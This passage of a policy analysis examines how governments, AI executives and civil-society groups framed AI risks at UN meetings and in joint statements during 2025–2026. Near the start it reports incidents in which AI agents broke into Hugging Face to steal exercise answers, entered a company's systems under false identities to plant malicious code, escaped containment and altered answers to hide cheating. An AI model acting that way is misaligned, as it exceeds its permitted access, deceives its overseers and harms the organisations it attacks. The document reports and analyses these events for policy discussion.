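The 2026 meeting was the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the research organisation Security Council Report (cited in Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and explained his reasons five weeks later in an essay, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026).

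Barrot began with the July breakout, writing that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Barrot also wrote that several versions of Anthropic's Claude model had entered a company's systems without permission and used false identities to try to plant malicious code. He added that governments would be naive to think they knew about every incident.

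France also needed a legal reason for the Council to discuss AI. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, again described three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). This time he cited incidents to support the last one, telling ambassadors that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

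He also rejected the companies' excuse that competition forces them to hurry, saying, "The race is not a law of nature." The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he answered, "They can." He asked for licences for frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Of these proposals, licensing is the most open to Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping.

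Concentration of power is the threat on Bengio's list that developing states already complain about. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei also told the Council that the power of AI should not end up with one company or country. However, Bengio and the developing states mean partly different things. Bengio fears that whoever holds the strongest models could dominate everyone else, and a cap on those models would reduce that risk. A minister in Kinshasa who complains that a few companies hold the technology usually wants a share of it, which a cap would not provide.

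### The executives' proposals

Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Companies should not build systems, he said, unless they have strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Xinhua's account gives three requests that he made to governments:

- common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and for assessing their risks;
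- a fast, accurate system for reporting and classifying AI incidents;
- secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts can warn one another about weaknesses.

Amodei, speaking by video link, proposed narrow agreements that even rival states could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said states would also need ways to evaluate frontier models and verify that others were keeping their promises. He asked for common tests for loss of control and misuse, and for a duty to notify others of incidents that matter for global security.

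All of this belongs to the catastrophe framing, but incident reporting could serve both concerns, depending on the definition Bengio asked for. Under Amodei's threshold, a state would report a model that broke into a power grid but not a welfare system that wrongly cut off several hundred families. A broader definition could cover both, but it would produce far more reports, and officials might miss the dangerous ones. Negotiators could keep one system with separate grades of severity, as nuclear regulators do with their seven-level international scale.

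Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, agreed that stronger global standards were needed after the incident. He wanted companies to share the full record of what an agent did. But according to Xinhua, he thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry" of powerful AI, because it could give attackers an edge over defenders and leave most companies and countries far behind a handful of others. He warned against basing decisions on science-fiction imagery and asked for wider use of open-source AI.

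His own company's defence against OpenAI's agents gave him a good argument. Hugging Face used a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). So safeguards intended to prevent misuse had hindered the victim of an attack. China, which also asked the Council for more open-source cooperation, could readily agree with this complaint about access from inside the industry.

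Open-source models conflict with Amodei's first proposal, however. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can run it without supervision, including somebody who wants help with a pathogen. A coalition that included both Delangue's supporters and Amodei's would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Countries that depend on free models would want a say in that decision.

### Governments that disagree with their own companies

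The American government told the Council not to create the international safeguards that the American executives had requested. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called ideological fixations on "social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" dangers to progress. He dismissed both people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about extinction, which gives the two groups a common opponent.

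A year later, after the breakouts, Kratsios acknowledged worries about control of AI but said they did not justify pausing development or constraining it with new global governance. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His government was meanwhile reaching its narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents, so it objects more to universal rules and bodies than to cooperation in general.

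Executives from frontier labs speak of catastrophe, but the current American government does not. The previous administration warned about repression in 2023. The common assumption that countries with frontier labs speak of catastrophe therefore does not describe the American position well under either administration.

The executives arguably risked little. The United States can veto any binding Council decision and had publicly rejected centralised control of AI a year earlier, so a company could ask for strict rules with little chance of getting them. Bengio's reply that companies could slow down by themselves strengthens this argument. On the other hand, Altman and Amodei contradicted the White House in front of its representative, and Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made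 by labs in San Francisco alone". Other governments can now cite that statement when his company opposes a national law.

China's government used all the vocabulary a shared coalition would need. In 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked for AI that respects human dignity and remains under human control, and for faster work to close the divide between rich and poor countries. In 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also wanted public regulation of technology companies.

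Some of this serves China directly. Ma attacked "decoupling", broken supply chains and artificial technological barriers, which is how Beijing describes American limits on selling advanced chips to China. His demand for access therefore covered Chinese laboratories as well as African classrooms. He did not offer to slow those laboratories down or let foreigners inspect them.

China and the United States also offered access to AI without asking for safety commitments. Ma promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. Kratsios promoted the export of complete American AI packages in 2025, and in 2026 he invited allies and partners to share in the benefits. These offers make issue linkage harder. Suppose a country would lose 3 from limits on frontier AI, and Europe offers it capacity funding worth 5 if it accepts them. The country gains 2, so it agrees. If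 Chinese training or American exports already provide 3 of that 5, Europe's money adds only 2, which is less than the country would lose, so it does better by refusing.

Britain came closest to adopting the executives' warnings. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that the companies were admitting they could not prevent disaster alone, and "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. This would move the search for common standards to a group of large economies where most developing countries have no seat.

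Russia's deputy ambassador told the same meeting that reducing risk begins with human control over AI. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he wanted each state to decide on those controls for itself and any dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

### What members from Africa, Asia and Latin America connected

Seven of the ten elected members in 2025 came from Africa, Asia, or Latin America and the Caribbean. The UN's transcript of that debate, produced by speech-recognition software, garbles some names but includes all seven statements. Each speaker had several minutes to speak about AI alone, so if a speaker didn't mention a concern, that means more here than in a short quotation from the General Debate.

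| Member, 2025 | Present harm | Access | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | None named | Infrastructure, investment, equal access | None named |
| Guyana | Cyberattacks, disinformation, evasion of sanctions | A Caribbean part in shaping AI | Misuse involving weapons of mass destruction |
| Pakistan | Autonomous munitions in the 2025 conflict with India | Capacity and a voice in the rules | Nuclear miscalculation |
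| Panama | False content, recruitment by extremists | Equal access | None named |
| Sierra Leone | Algorithmic bias | Skills and technology transfer | AI in nuclear command |
| Somalia | Algorithmic bias, loss of privacy | Local innovation, control of data | None named |
| South Korea | None named | "AI for all" | AI escaping human control |

All seven asked for access. Guyana, Pakistan and Sierra Leone also named both a present harm and a possible catastrophe, so they meet the weakest test of a coalition. The coding is slightly generous, because Somalia and Sierra Leone named bias as a problem without giving a case of it, and Pakistan's defence minister described the use of the munitions without mentioning anyone they had hurt.

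Only South Korea spoke of AI itself escaping control. President Lee compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow into a predator, and warned that a technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the Iron Curtain. The catastrophes that Guyana, Pakistan and Sierra Leone described all involved weapons. Pakistan's defence minister argued that AI makes it easier to start a war and leaves less time to stop one, and he could point to a recent conflict between two nuclear-armed neighbours. Foreign ministries can discuss weapons much more easily than a rogue research model, because weapons already have victims, treaties and specialist diplomats.

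Speakers also differed in how they connected the risks. Guyana's foreign minister listed weapons of mass destruction and breaches of privacy together without elaborating. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, said that Africans had suffered after earlier inventions, and cited the ships that carried people into slavery and the gunpowder used against Africans in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He wanted a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies, and asked designers of the most advanced models to prevent discriminatory results. For Kabba, the people who suffer from a technology are usually those who had no say in it. That reasoning also applies to a model that escapes control, though he applied it only to bias, inequality and weapons.

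Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, gave the best figures on access. He said Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that its internet coverage is 38 per cent, against a world average above 68 per cent. He also set conditions on AI's use, and came closer than any other speaker on access to making a claim about dignity. He insisted that a human make any decision to use lethal force, and said that Africa refused to be a "lab rat" for testing AI, particularly in the military.

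Panama asked for independent audits of AI systems and objected that private developers escaped public scrutiny. Such audits, like outside testing of frontier models, could help address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Panama's list of principles included non-discrimination and effective human control, so its position could support a shared text even though its speaker did not mention any catastrophe.

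Countries still raised access to AI in 2026, despite France's narrower topic. Of Pakistan, Congo and Liberia, Pakistan linked access to loss of control most explicitly, combining a warning about gatekeeping with calls for pacing. Congo's foreign minister complained about being treated as a mere user. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, was the most willing to act early. He said the Council could not wait for a total collapse before building collective defences, and he warned against both too much regulation and too little. His reasoning resembles the precautionary principle, and Liberia has no frontier laboratory of its own.

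### Whether the Council is the wrong forum

In the 2025 debate, Russia made the most detailed case against discussing AI in the Council. Its representative said he could not see how a topic as general as AI fitted the Council's mandate. He also complained that Western states held too many of the fifteen seats and might impose rules that preserved their technological lead. He preferred bodies where every country takes part, such as the UN's new mechanism on cyber security and the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

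The complaint about seats is fair, since NATO countries held six of the Council's fifteen seats (40 per cent) in 2025 but make up about 17 per cent of the UN's membership. The argument about the mandate is weaker, and Russia undermined it in the same speech by saying that an AI race could pose an existential risk to humanity. Such a danger surely concerns international peace and security, and Liberia's ambassador said that any technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council".

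Russia's alternatives would also let states block decisions. Talks in Geneva work by consensus, so every party, including Russia, has something like a veto.

The usual objection to Council action on AI is that the United States and China can each veto any decision that would bind the laboratories they host. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) finds that the permanent members lack the consensus to create even a subsidiary body on AI. It also reports that the Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI, and that its procedures assume members can identify an attacker, which is difficult when an autonomous agent does the damage. The Council has not worked out when AI would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, a finding that would allow it to impose sanctions or authorise force.

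Any limit on frontier models needs American and Chinese consent, whichever body writes it. Moving the subject to the General Assembly would not solve the problem of the veto, because the Assembly cannot bind the laboratories' home governments. The Security Council could extend a limit to every other state, since its decisions bind them all. In 2004 its resolution 1540 obliged all states to stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Amodei's ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be a natural extension of that resolution, and neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious reason to veto it.

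Developing countries might object to binding Council rules on AI. When the Council negotiated resolution 1540, several states objected that fifteen governments were legislating for everybody. Pakistan, then an elected member, was among the critics, although it voted for the text. Such a decision passes with nine votes if no permanent member vetoes it, and 178 of the UN's 193 members have no vote. A ban on AI-designed pathogens might overcome that objection. A licensing system for advanced models probably would not, because it would confirm the fear that a few governments intend to decide who may have the technology.

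Permanent members cannot veto a meeting, so any elected member can choose a different subject from France's during its month as president. In 2025, Slovenia proposed regular briefings on AI by the Secretary-General, and *Aware but Unwired* recommends something similar. So far the outside briefers have been scientists and company leaders, but an African president of the Council could invite people misidentified by an algorithm or injured by a drone to speak beside the chief executive of an AI laboratory.

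The Security Council's mandate would still favour the catastrophe framing. A biased loan system in one country is rarely a threat to international peace, and a state that raised it would likely be told that it belongs in the Human Rights Council. Present harms can most easily reach the Security Council's agenda through operations it controls. Somalia suggested in 2025 that the Council promote guidelines for AI in peacekeeping that cover bias, privacy and the protection of vulnerable groups. The Council could write such guidelines into the mandate of a mission that uses drones or facial recognition. The United States could veto that mandate, but it would have less reason to, because the rules would apply to peacekeepers and not to American AI laboratories.

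## What civil society groups asked governments for

Civil society groups have no vote at the UN, so they sent most of their demands about AI to the Global Dialogue, which took written submissions in spring 2026. The submissions are easier to compare than speeches because everyone answered the same questionnaire and could choose up to four priorities from seven themes.

Human rights, Global South and AI safety organisations all took part, and the first two groups overlap. The 25 members of the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), for example, include Access Now, which defends rights online; ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression; and Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights group from Nigeria.

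### What the groups meant by safety

At least four of the groups chose both "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and human rights as priorities, but they meant different things by safety. The Global South Alliance wrote in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that trustworthy AI needs democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical robustness. It criticized past summits for a "narrow focus" on AI safety and wanted rules based on existing harms "rather than shaped primarily by hypothetical future risks". The harms it cited included the exploitation of data workers and unequal access to education.

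The Global Digital Rights Coalition made the same complaint a week later in almost the same words, but it dropped "primarily", which makes its rejection stronger. The two passages probably come from one draft, so they are better read as one opinion with many backers than as two independent ones.

CCG, a law school research centre in Delhi, and GNI, an alliance of companies, rights groups and academics, run a joint project called MAP-AI. CCG and GNI (2026) asked the UN to move beyond frontier risks "like nuclear and biosecurity" and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Joanna Bryson (2026), a computer scientist who writes on AI ethics, wanted "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". She also asked for human control of AI, which she treats as a matter of product law.

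The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) raises a different objection, which safety campaigners would find easier to meet. The forum cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Bengio, as evidence that AI harms are growing. It objected that a "pro-industry approach" dominates safety debates, which produce voluntary promises but no binding rules. It wanted an independent body to require risk assessments before companies release high-risk systems and audits afterwards, and Bengio could support most of this.

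The forum also wanted rich states to pay. It asked governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle in climate law that every state shares a duty but those with more means and more blame owe more. It also asked for a public fund to build AI research centres in developing countries, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African technology policy organisation, the forum and the Global South Alliance also called for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using systems such as spyware, social scoring and remote biometric recognition. These groups already combine concern about present harms with demands for access, though they want publicly controlled computing and not just cheaper American models.

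### What the safety organisations offered

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disasters, gave delegates its *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), arranged under the Dialogue's own headings. The fact sheet reports 44 documented cases of AI agents acting against their users' intentions. It also reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year, and that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

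The fact sheet covers all three framings but contains no demands. In February, the Future of Life Institute (2026) had asked India, the host of that month's AI summit, to help set up joint evaluations of extreme-risk capabilities and to bring the Global South into work on biosecurity and loss of control. These proposals would give poorer states a larger part in the catastrophe agenda without changing the agenda itself.

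In its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried to address both concerns with one measure. It proposed that governments measure an "autonomy gap", the difference between how much independence the law allows an AI system and how much the system has in practice. If the law requires an official to decide every benefit claim but staff approve whatever the software recommends, the gap is wide. An inspector could look for the same gap in a laboratory's AI agents. The think tank also asked for AI chips that keep tamper-evident records of training runs, which neutral inspectors could check.

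The method depends on a law that sets the permitted level. Many countries regulate benefit decisions, but few regulate how independently an AI research agent may act, so early reports would probably cover present harms and leave out loss of control.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue drew about 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries. In its *Oral Statement* (2026), Access Now asked for binding rules on surveillance technology and a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of the laws of war. Its policy analyst Franco Giandana Gigena, who delivered the statement on 7 July, told delegates that people need agency as well as access.

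The next day, 180 people met at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) lists 70 attendees from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 academics, 19 government representatives, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks. The UN human rights office and several rights and Global South coalitions hosted the sessions. No organisation devoted mainly to preventing an AI catastrophe hosted one, although some may have sent people.

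Even so, participants asked for something close to what safety campaigners demand. Besides red lines, liability and remedies for victims, they wanted developers to have duties on "controllability". Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists these duties among the commitments to pursue before the next Dialogue. Neither summary defines "controllability", which could mean that a developer must be able to shut a model down or that a doctor must be able to overrule one.

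Participants in another session criticised safety research for studying what frontier models can do and neglecting the conditions in which people use them. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which is preparing its own safety report for the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland, pointed out that users can bypass a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data. This is probably the best practical subject for cooperation raised in Geneva. Weak safeguards in Hausa or Khmer expose local users to abuse and could also help someone seeking instructions for a weapon, so both camps have a reason to fund the same tests.

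Five coalitions then wrote a joint account, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July. The contributors were MAP-AI, the Global South Alliance, the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global Digital Rights Coalition and civil society groups from the Gender in Digital Coalition. They complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little part in the Dialogue and that civil society groups had few chances to speak directly with governments. They wanted the co-chairs' official summary to adopt a precautionary approach and name specific uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend.

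Their list included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that makes targeting decisions without meaningful human control, and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. MAP-AI had asked in May to move beyond nuclear and biosecurity risks, so its name on this list is a small shift. Rights groups had listed mass-casualty misuse alongside social scoring and judged both by the same legal test, whether human rights law could ever justify the use. If governments had agreed to this list, it would have met the second test of a coalition, that an agreed text names both concerns.

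The coalitions noted that human oversight becomes more urgent as AI agents act more independently. They did not name loss of control, but they asked that an accountable person take part in decisions. That rule would help someone denied a loan by an agent, but it would have done little about the July breakout, when OpenAI's agents left the environment that people were supposed to be overseeing.

### A Global South critique of access

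Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, published the sharpest criticism of the meeting in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They praised the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, for a consultation in which more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. They objected mainly to the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, which they said obscures who profits when "a brittle and risky technology" spreads and whether AI helps development projects at all.

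The Group of 77 had put access first at the same meeting. A diplomat who describes access as the Global South's priority is therefore giving its governments' view, and some of its researchers disagree.

Aneja and Gupta also wrote that delegates discussed harms without saying who caused them. Military AI, domestic surveillance and the United States were largely missing. They accepted that the UN lacks the authority to enforce anything agreed in a dialogue. They suggested giving regulators and campaigners tools such as procurement standards and disclosure rules, which a government can use on its own when it buys a system, regardless of the US position.

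They also proposed that the Dialogue separate harms that researchers have already documented from issues that need more discussion, and set enforceable red lines for the documented harms. This is sensible, but it would favour action on present harms, because nobody can document a catastrophe before it happens. To get red lines on catastrophic risks, safety campaigners would need to argue that incidents like the July breakout count as documented evidence.

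### The call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the best-known attempt to bring both camps under one text, came a year before the 2026 General Assembly. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it on 22 September 2025 at a high-level UN meeting. The Global Call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists the organisers as the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, all of which work on the risks of advanced AI.

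Civil society groups asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI prohibitions with robust enforcement, a deadline that now looks out of reach. Their text warns of engineered pandemics and weakening human control, and also of mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed it at first, and those totals have since passed 300 and 90.

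The organisations listed on the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include both groups concerned with catastrophe and groups concerned with present harms. The former include the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development. The latter include Paradigm Initiative, Digital Futures Lab, the Thai rights group Manushya Foundation, and the CyberPeace Institute. Chinese organisations signed too, including the developer Z.ai. But Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Amnesty International are absent, and only two of the Global Digital Rights Coalition's 25 members, Paradigm Initiative and the CyberPeace Institute, are on the list.

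The organisers deliberately endorsed no particular red line, which is one reason so many could sign. They gave examples, including bans on mass surveillance and on AI that copies itself without permission, but left the choice to later talks. They then held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six areas of risk came up every time.

Rights groups meanwhile drew up their own lists. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the British human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reserves red lines for harms so closely tied to a system's purpose that no safeguard is enough. The table compares its examples with the workshops' six areas and the list in the five coalitions' joint account.

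| Subject | Red lines workshops | Global Partners Digital | Five coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biometric mass surveillance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Social scoring | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive policing | No | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | No |
| Offensive hacking | Yes | No | No |
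| Children's safety, as a separate item | Yes | No | No |

Only manipulation appears on all three lists, and the groups may not mean the same thing by it. The workshops focused on mass influence, while the coalitions referred to deceptive product design. Both rights lists give only examples, so a "No" may just be an omission. The organisers chose whom to invite to the workshops, which may explain why surveillance, one of their own examples, isn't among the six areas.

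The bans would also restrict different groups. A ban on biometric surveillance would mostly affect police forces and their suppliers, including those in poorer countries, while a ban on self-copying AI would affect a few laboratories. A government could therefore support "red lines" in a speech and mean only the ones that place no burden on it.

### The statement on superintelligence

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a shorter and much more specific text. Nolan (2025) reported the launch for Fortune in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The text has more than 71,000 signatures.

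*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists signatories from Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, to Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty, and Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also signed. Robinson, who had also signed the red lines call, argued that the pursuit of superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity".

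The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions losses of "freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" before it mentions human extinction, but the proposed prohibition would not affect any existing AI system. A police force could keep using a system that misidentifies suspects without breaching the prohibition. A group like Access Now could agree with the statement and still find that it does nothing for the people the group defends. The statement's release names no rights organisation among the notable signatories.

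The people who declined to sign had varied reasons:

- Heads of frontier companies: according to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, whose writer invited the chief executives of all the American ones, none signed. Altman and Amodei had both signed the extinction statement of 2023, which asked them to stop nothing.
- Policy analysts: thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the text counterproductive and silly. He thought that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".
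- Safety researchers: *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* concerns a separate statement for people in the field, which some declined to sign although they agreed with it.

The clearest objections from people concerned with present harm date back to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Bender agreed that the companies were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone was building a "digital mind", according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Torres argued that longtermists had helped start the race by presenting advanced AI as humanity's saviour.

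The two sides share one premise, that people can choose not to build superintelligence. Anyone who signs a prohibition on it has to believe this. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises technology leaders for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and Access Now told the Dialogue that AI is "a governable technology".

### What a shared signature proves

Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian rights group, signed the red lines call in September 2025. In April 2026 it joined Global Partners Digital (2026) and four other groups in a submission that put red lines first among its priorities. In May, a coalition it belongs to asked governments to focus on lived realities rather than hypothetical future risks. The 2025 signature shows that the group is willing to appear in public beside people who fear extinction. The May submission suggests that this did not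 change what it asks for when it has to choose, although a coalition's text may not match the views of each member.

Rights groups trace the idea of "red lines", one of their leading demands, to the UN human rights office, which asked for moratoria on high-risk AI systems in 2021, so the demand does not appear to have originated with the call.

A missing signature is even weaker evidence. Access Now may have disagreed with the red lines call, disliked the organisers or never received an invitation. Some safety researchers refused to sign a statement they believed was true.

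The money and staff time a group commits are better evidence of an alliance than its name on a joint statement. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, best known for warning about superintelligence, announced that it would help Florida's government create a form for reporting harms from AI companion apps and train crisis counsellors. This is work on a present harm, but it was a fairly easy choice because child safety is popular and the work does not require the institute to compromise on its main concern. Lobbying for a ban on biometric surveillance would be much stronger evidence, because many police forces and interior ministries would oppose the ban.

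## Which risks the agreed texts on civilian AI name

Governments also sign joint statements, and they have to agree with other governments on every phrase. Between November 2023 and February 2026 they agreed on seven prominent texts about civilian AI. This section compares those texts using the second test of a coalition, which is whether an agreed text names both present harm and catastrophe.

The table quotes the wording each answer is based on. "In general terms" means that governments promised to respect human rights but did not name discrimination or an injury to dignity.

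| Text | Discrimination or dignity | Access | Loss of control | Agreed by | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes: "bias mitigation" | Yes: "help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" | Yes: "unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No |
| US-led Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Yes: "lead to discrimination" | Yes: "digital divides between and within countries" | No | All UN members, without a vote | No |
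| China-led Assembly resolution, July 2024 | In general terms: "human rights" | Yes: "capacity-building" | No | All UN members, without a vote | No |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Yes: "hate speech and discrimination" | Yes: "Close all digital divides" | No; nearest is "human oversight of technology" | All UN members, without a vote | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes: "human dignity and individual autonomy" | No | No | 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states drafted it | Yes, for states that ratify it |
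| Paris summit statement, 2025 | In general terms: "human rights based" | Yes: "reduce digital divides" | No | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | No |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Not as a named harm | Yes: "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI" | No | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No |

Six of the seven texts name access, four name discrimination or dignity, and only one, the Bletchley Declaration, names loss of control. Britain negotiated that declaration outside the UN with countries it invited. Its signatories also came closest to naming the other catastrophic risk, mass-casualty misuse, when they expressed special concern about biotechnology.

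### What the Bletchley signatories promised

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with AI systems already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and lists fairness, privacy and bias mitigation among the matters that need attention. It then turns to frontier AI, where the signatories expect substantial risks from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That wording is milder than "loss of control" but refers to the same danger.

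The signatories promised much more on frontier AI than on bias and privacy or on access to AI. On bias and privacy they welcomed efforts in "existing fora", which left the work to other organisations. On access they welcomed policies that could help developing countries. On frontier AI they resolved to keep cooperating, to support a research network and to meet again in 2024. The agenda at the end of the declaration covers only frontier risk, so although the declaration mentions algorithmic bias, it gives governments no next steps on it.

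Even the promises on frontier AI are loose. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times, and the signatories resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks.

The American government was pressing for more attention to present harm at the time. Kamala Harris, then vice president, called for action on the full spectrum of AI risks in a London speech on the summit's first day. She described an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked whether that was not "existential for him". The speech shows that a country with frontier AI labs was emphasising present harms on the same day it signed a warning about catastrophe, though it does not prove that American diplomats wrote the passage on bias.

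Eleven members of the Group of 77 besides China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, among them Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Nigeria's government accepted the declaration's phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but in 2026, with the same vice president in office, it told the General Assembly that it would not surrender to "paranoia". Either its view changed or it never gave the phrase much weight.

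### The General Assembly's texts of 2024

The General Assembly's resolution does not mention "issues of control", which the United States had accepted as a risk at Bletchley less than five months earlier. In the preamble, states warn that improper or malicious use of AI could widen digital divides, reinforce bias and lead to discrimination. The closest they come to naming a catastrophic risk is a reference to accidents and threats from malicious actors. The resolution excludes military AI.

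The US-led General Assembly resolution is stronger on present harm than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. Rights groups rely on the same idea when they ask for red lines. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus.

American officials partly explained how they reached the wording. One told reporters that there had been "lots of heated conversations", including with China, Russia and Cuba, and that the result balanced development against the protection of human rights. On that account, the compromise was between access to AI and protection from its present harms. No government appears to have said publicly that it asked the Americans to leave out loss of control. The simplest explanation for the omission is that the Americans never proposed including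 it, because they were writing a text on sustainable development that needed the support of every region.

China joined the sponsors of the American resolution (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025), and in July the United States supported China's resolution on capacity-building. Anyone who searches China's resolution for the word "discrimination" could be misled, because states call there for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which protects companies. That would benefit Chinese firms, which face American limits on buying advanced chips, but not a person whom an algorithm wrongly refused a loan.

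China omitted loss of control even though it knew of the problem, having signed the Bletchley Declaration. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, describes how the Chinese government's initiatives and frameworks address the risk. Zeng Yi, who warned the Security Council about extinction in 2023, led the work on that report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had argued in 2019 that the camps concerned with near-term and long-term AI risks needed each other. They write that countries' different levels of development and priorities obstruct cooperation. A Chinese diplomat seeking the Group of 77's support would have had good reason to keep to the priority the group's members already shared.

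The Global Digital Compact came closer to naming both risks. In it, governments recognise "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and the need for human oversight of technology. These phrases are too general to pass the second test, because either camp could cite them. The compact's mention of discrimination comes in a passage about online abuse and does not refer to biased decisions by AI systems.

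The compact is more specific about access and who takes part. In it, governments asked for the "full and equal representation of all countries" in governing AI and agreed to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly created both the following year.

Natorski finds three recurring patterns in the language of multilateral texts on AI. Governments present AI as the start of a new era, treat its spread as inevitable, and pair every opportunity with a risk. The pairing makes consensus easy because each delegation can find a sentence that reflects its view. Less obviously, governments that have agreed AI's spread is inevitable have little reason to discuss whether anyone should slow it down, and they do not call for pacing in any of the seven texts.

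### What the Group of 77's former negotiator thinks

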